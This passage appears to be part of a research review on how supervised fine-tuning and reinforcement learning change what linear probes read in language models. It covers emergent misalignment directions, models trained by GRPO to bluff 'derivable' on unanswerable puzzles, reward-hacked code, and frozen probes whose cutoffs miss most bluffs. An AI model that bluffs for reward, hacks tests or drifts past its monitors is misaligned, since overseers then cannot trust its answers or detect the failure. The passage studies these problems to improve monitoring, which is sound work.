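In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and tested it on FalseQA, where some questions rest on a false premise. The model admitted ignorance much less often after the fine-tuning. But probes refitted after the fine-tuning distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a high AUROC at every layer, and so did frozen probes from before it.

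They conclude that the model still recognises the limits of its knowledge and has only stopped expressing them. The probes do not establish this, because a false premise is visible in the question itself. Kamiński and colleagues show that some unanswerable questions can be identified from word frequencies alone. A probe that detects a question's wording would still work after fine-tuning, whether or not the model had any sense of its own ignorance.

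Shi and colleagues also report that honesty returned within 60 steps of training on examples of refusal. This too is weaker evidence than it looks. In their main comparison, the same kind of training raised the FalseQA F1 score from 57 to 69, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23 to 21 percentage points. The model must have been refusing more questions of both kinds.

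Their repair method is more convincing. It restores the pre-fine-tuning weights of selected neurons and adds a small correction. On four of five test sets the gap in refusal rates widened, in one case from 14 to 36 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed. If reverting a limited set of weights restores selective refusal, the fine-tuning must have left intact some of what selective refusal depends on.

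### Personas and emergent misalignment

Much of the support for the second account comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two explanations that rely on directions. Chen and colleagues (2025) compute "persona vectors" from the difference between activations under evil and kind system prompts, and find that narrow fine-tuning causes broad persona shifts. Soligo and colleagues (2025) find that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets have similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

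If fine-tuning shifts all activations by the same amount along such a vector, a probe's AUROC stays the same. To notice the shift, a developer has to compare a frozen probe's raw scores before and after fine-tuning.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. At the last token of the prompt, in layer 23, activations moved towards each copy's misalignment direction on all ten test prompts. Three attention heads, components that pass information between token positions, were among the five largest contributors in every copy. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's, harmful answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, 51% to 13% in the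 financial copy and 42% to 11% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads had much less effect. The replacement test used only nine prompts, and the directions were all computed from answers written by the medical copy, which may make the three copies look more alike than they are.

Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed that the directions agree when the datasets have a similar format, but not otherwise:

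| Datasets used for fine-tuning | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice (Olmo) | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code (Olmo) | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes (Qwen) | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice written as code (Qwen) | 0.46 |

The last row isolates the effect of format, because nothing else differs. Removing one model's direction from another could also increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. A probe for "misalignment" fitted on one such model might therefore fail on another.

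They also showed that the closer a prompt's activation in the original model was to the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 settings, though it was this strong partly because they averaged prompts in groups and chose the best layer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. So even where fine-tuning creates a new direction, its effects depend on the original model's geometry.

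### Which theory predicted these changes

None of these studies predicted its results from a theory of training geometry. The superficial alignment hypothesis predates the results, and Laubrock considers it partly supported. But it does not specify angles, layers or concepts, and the changes at the statement in OLMo 2 and the losses in OLMo 3 are evidence against it.

The labels view can explain why directions change most where the answer forms, because that is where fine-tuning supplies the labels. Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but none to judge authorship. Such requests give affirmative and negated statements the same two answers, which would make their truth directions more parallel, as happened in both models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the truthfulness direction was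 very similar in base and post-trained models, while the refusal direction differed and transferred poorly. This also fits the labels view, because post-training teaches refusal directly, whereas most of its examples do not ask for a verdict on truth. But the labels view is a theory of the last layer, so it cannot explain why the repair in OLMo 2 first appeared at the statement in layer 12.

The usefulness view explains why authorship, truth and evaluation awareness are readable before fine-tuning. It does not predict what happens to them afterwards.

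On the inputs view, we would expect fine-tuning to build on existing directions. In Yang and colleagues' linear network, a weak component grows exponentially. If two components grow at the same rate and one starts a thousand times weaker, it needs about seven more growth times (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9) to reach the same strength. A short fine-tuning run may end before that. However, their solution assumes that the output weights adapt immediately, which is what the first account needs to explain.

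Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that broad misalignment appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that it appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. This timing fits less well with the view that harmful advice on different subjects shares a component, because a shared component should grow before anything specific to one dataset. But they measured behaviour, so a shared direction could have been growing before it affected the answers. Frozen and refitted probes on the same checkpoints would show whether it was.

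## How reinforcement learning changes what a probe reads

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model answers to imitate, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) only scores the answers the model produces. A developer who trained a probe before RLVR needs to know whether it still works afterwards, especially if RLVR has made the model less honest. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this and found that the answer depends on whether the probe has to rank examples or apply a fixed cutoff.

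### What a GRPO step does

Bottman and Oblomkov's main task is a logic puzzle. The prompt lists facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a given goal follows from them. It can answer "derivable" and add a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A program could check both the proof and the list, but they still gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate tasks such as code review, where no test can confirm that a program is correct. When the goal does not follow, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns 0.6. The honest answer can earn more, for example 0.831, but only if the list is right.

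In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, the answers sampled for the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. (Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov leave out.)

A group of eight answers to an underivable puzzle might contain five bluffs, two honest answers with correct lists and one honest answer with a mistake in its list. The average reward is then (5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.831)/8 ≈ 0.583. Each bluff has an advantage of 0.017, each correct honest answer has 0.248, and the honest answer with the mistake has −0.583. The advantages add up to 0.086 for the bluffs and −0.086 for the honest answers, so this group makes bluffing slightly more likely, even though the two highest-reward answers were honest.

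This calculation contains no label for honesty and no term for activations. Activations change only because the weights that produce them change, so any effect on a probe is a by-product.

### When a step makes the model more honest

Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty as the share of underivable puzzles on which the model answers "underivable". This measures behaviour, and a model that answered "underivable" to every puzzle would score 100%.

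Let h be the probability that the model answers "underivable" on a given puzzle, and n the number of answers in a group. On average, the group pushes the log-odds of this verdict by an amount proportional to

(n − 1)·h(1 − h)·(expected reward for "underivable" − expected reward for "derivable").

The factor h(1 − h) is small when the model nearly always gives the same verdict, because training cannot favour one verdict over the other when a group contains only one. On an underivable puzzle, the difference in rewards is pr − b, where p is the chance that the model's list is correct, r is the reward for a correct list, and b is the reward for a bluff. On a derivable puzzle, the difference is negative because "underivable" is the wrong verdict.

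The same weights produce the verdicts on all puzzles, so training on derivable puzzles also pushes the model towards "derivable" on underivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add up both effects. They assume that steps are small and replace the interaction between each pair of puzzles with an average for that kind of pair. A step then raises honesty exactly when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s·(W_o/W_t)·(c/b).

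The values below are for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had first fine-tuned on such puzzles.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Reward for "derivable" without a valid proof | 0.6 |
| r | Reward for "underivable" with a correct list | 0.831 |
| p̃ | Share of lists that are correct, weighted towards puzzles on which the model still gives both verdicts | 0.78 |
| W_o/W_t | Sum of h(1 − h) over derivable puzzles, divided by the same sum over underivable ones | 1.57 |
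| c | How much more "derivable" earns than "underivable" on a derivable puzzle | about 1 |
| s | Effect of an update on a derivable puzzle on the verdict for an underivable one, relative to the effect of an update on another underivable puzzle | 1.03 |

The left side is 0.78 × 0.831/0.6 ≈ 1.08. On the right, κ is 1.03 × 1.57/0.6 ≈ 2.7, so 1 + κ is about 3.7. The first steps should therefore make the model less honest, even though an honest answer earns more on average than a bluff (0.65 against 0.6).

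In one run with these rewards, honesty fell from 99% to 84% by step 40. Meanwhile, the model's answers to derivable puzzles quickly became almost unanimous, so W_o shrank and κ fell towards zero. The right side first reached the left side at step 13. Honesty in the training samples began to rise only at step 34, partly because the optimiser averages over past steps and so keeps moving in the old direction for a while. By step 100, honesty had risen to 94%.

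Once κ is small, the outcome depends mainly on whether pr/b is above or below 1. At 0.80, honesty fell to almost zero within 40 steps in every run. At 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to 68–85% because the model's lists became more accurate during training. In a control, honest answers received r at random, with the same average reward at the start, so more accurate lists earned nothing extra. Honesty collapsed in all four control runs at 0.95.

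Raising r changes how readily a model gives a particular verdict, which improves honesty only when that verdict is right. In a similar task with Python functions, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded two code models three times as much on average for claiming a bug as for answering "correct". After this training, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%.

### Ranking survives while the cutoff fails

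Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles. The probe used activations at the last prompt token, from the layer where it worked best, and was 99% accurate on held-out puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to ten models trained from the same base. After training, these models answered "underivable" on at most 1% of underivable puzzles.

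The frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well in all ten, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cutoff, it classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. A developer who used it as an alarm would have missed most of the bluffs.

Both can be true because, in the collapsed models, the probe's scores for underivable puzzles rose above the cutoff of zero, but most stayed below its scores for derivable puzzles. Underivable puzzles averaged between −18 and −9 in models that stayed honest, and between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models. Derivable puzzles in the collapsed models averaged between +22 and +27.

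Suppose the average score of underivable puzzles rises from −14 to +8, derivable puzzles average +25, and scores have a standard deviation of 7 within each class. With the cutoff at zero, the probe misclassifies only 2% of underivable puzzles before the shift and 87% after it, but the AUROC is still high, at 0.96. Moving the cutoff to 16.5, halfway between the two new averages, reduces the error to 11% in each class. The probe's direction is still useful, but finding the new cutoff requires labelled examples from the new model.

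The measured values follow this pattern:

| Run | Honest answers at the end | Frozen AUROC | Frozen accuracy | Refitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pr/b = 0.40 | 0% | 0.916 | 50.8% | 97.5% |
| pr/b = 0.95, random payment | 1% | 0.987 | 72.5% | 97.9% |
| pr/b = 0.93 | 35% | 0.999 | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| pr/b = 1.07 | 94% | 1.000 | 95.8% | 98.8% |

Half of the test puzzles are derivable, so an accuracy near 50% means the probe puts almost every puzzle in one class. Refitted probes were at least 97.5% accurate in all ten collapsed models, so a linear probe could still separate the two classes. On harder puzzles, where the original probe had been only 90% accurate, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.895 to 0.953 in the six collapsed runs.

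Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth. The activations do distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, but the probe may be reading the model's own answer rather than a separate representation of the truth. The base model was 99% honest on these puzzles, so the true answer and the model's answer were nearly the same label when Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe, which is the aliasing problem again. The probe also reads activations at the position just before the answer, where we would expect them to encode what the model is about to say.

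The probe may therefore track the model's own log-odds between the two verdicts. The measured s is close to 1, which means that before training, an update moved these log-odds by about the same amount on every puzzle. A large common shift would make the model answer "derivable" every time without changing how its log-odds rank the puzzles. The log-odds would then still carry information about which puzzles are derivable, and only the threshold between the two answers would be wrong. Measuring how well the log-odds rank the puzzles in the collapsed models would test this explanation.

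### Studies where directions drift

Two other studies found larger changes, though neither is about honesty. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through GRPO training on a coding reward. They again probed for which item the prompt had paired with a name, and compared a frozen probe with probes refitted at each checkpoint.

| Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
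|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Refitted | 0.864 | 0.792 |

The frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as the refitted one. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing the refitted probe's loss to missing information and the frozen probe's additional loss to a change of direction, because the comparison does not separate the two. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff, so a shift of all activations could lower the frozen probe's accuracy even if its directions still ranked the examples well, as happened with the logic puzzles. The AUROC for each item would help to tell these cases apart.

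The refitted probe's loss is also uncertain. In a related test with ten pairs in the prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 training steps, while a refitted probe showed no clear trend. All these results come from a single training run.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a public version trained by GRPO on school maths problems. The concept was whether a prompt asks for reasoning (a maths problem) or recall (a factual question). In each of the 28 layers, Nabi computed the concept's direction before and after training as the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of prompt. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, an angle of about 63°, and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. Refitted probes still reached an AUROC of 1.00.

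Nabi did not test a frozen probe, and we cannot infer from the cosine alone how well one would have done. If only the direction changes and activations spread equally in all directions, a frozen probe keeps 45% of the separation between classes. Its AUROC would then be 0.74 if the classes were originally two standard deviations apart, and 0.995 if they were eight apart, as may be the case for such an easy distinction.

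The measured size of the turn may also be unreliable, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a cosine between raw activations. In one model, Tsatsos found raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were averaged, and therefore rescaled the coordinates before comparing directions. Nabi did not train the second model and makes no claim about how its developer trained it, so some of the change may not come from GRPO. A classifier using only word frequencies separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, so the direction may mostly encode subject matter.

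Bottman and Oblomkov mention a result closer to deception. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) could still separate hacked from honest code after RLVR when they fitted a probe to the trained model using examples from that kind of task. Refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. This suggests that refitting helps only if the new examples resemble the behaviour the developer wants to detect.

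Training can degrade a probe when that probe supplies the reward. However, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that refitted linear probes recovered the concept in most settings.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

One reason for these mixed results is that reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal or hardly at all. Tsatsos planned to test harm probes on models trained only by reinforcement learning, but left them out after a preliminary run in which the activations for each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model. Testing a probe on a model that has barely changed can't show whether probes still work after reinforcement learning changes a model substantially. In Nabi's comparison, the corresponding similarity in the last layer was only 0.49.

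Two theories explain why the change might usually be small. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that RLVR mostly takes place in a "lazy" regime, where a model with weights θ stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

In this regime, the model solves new tasks by reweighting features it already has. They report that such approximations often closely match models trained with RLVR, and that the models' features drift very little. They expect a model to leave this regime after long training on problems that are hard for the base model. If they are right, frozen probes should become less accurate mainly after that kind of training. However, they did not test any concept probes.

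*The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that RLVR barely rotated the main directions of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them substantially more. The same difference appeared between two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to similar maths performance, one with RLVR and the other with supervised fine-tuning.

Training can change a model little overall and still shift its representations substantially along the direction a probe uses. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, the representations of underivable puzzles had moved along the probe's direction by roughly half the distance between the two classes. A small update can cause such a shift if it is concentrated along the direction that determines the answer.

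The layer a probe reads may also affect how well it holds up under reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes activations using a fixed dictionary of features, computed with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks an activation down into a few active features). About 28% of the active features changed over training. With a separate dictionary fitted at each of several depths, the largest change in any feature was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 in layer 27. The logic-puzzle results hint at a similar pattern. In the ten collapsed models, the probe's AUROC was 0.92–0.99 in layer 27, but a frozen probe for layer 25 scored 0.99–1.00. Developers may therefore get more durable probes from slightly earlier layers, if the concept is already readable there.

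### What the theories foresaw

None of the four views of training geometry predicted these results in advance. The most successful forecast was about behaviour. Before training a model on harder puzzles at pr/b = 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that each ordinary run had a 4–13% chance of ending honest and predicted that every run with random payments would collapse. None of the three ordinary runs ended honest, and all three with random payments collapsed. They based the forecast on their condition for a single step and an assumption about how fast the model's lists improve. The condition uses geometry, because s compares gradient directions, but they measured s instead of deriving it, and the condition does not predict what happens to activations or probes.

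The labels view predicts that once a model gives both kinds of puzzle the same verdict, their activations will move together until a probe can no longer separate them. This seems wrong here, because refitted probes still separated them almost perfectly. The evidence against the view is weak, though, since the runs lasted at most 160 steps and this collapse needs long training. The two kinds of puzzle also differed in reward, because answering "derivable" with a valid proof received a reward of 1 instead of 0.6. Working out whether a goal follows also helps a model write a valid proof, so the usefulness view can explain why the distinction survived, but only after the fact.

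The inputs view is of little use for reinforcement learning so far. Its exact results assume fixed targets, but GRPO reinforces answers that the model generates, and these change as the model learns.

The two theories of small changes come closest to making a geometric prediction. *The Path Not Taken*, which appeared before these probe experiments, implies that old directions should survive RLVR better than they survive supervised fine-tuning. The probe's ranking survived on logic puzzles, which fits this prediction, but the large turn in direction that Nabi found does not. Neither theory predicts that the probe's cutoff would fail, which mattered most for detecting bluffs.
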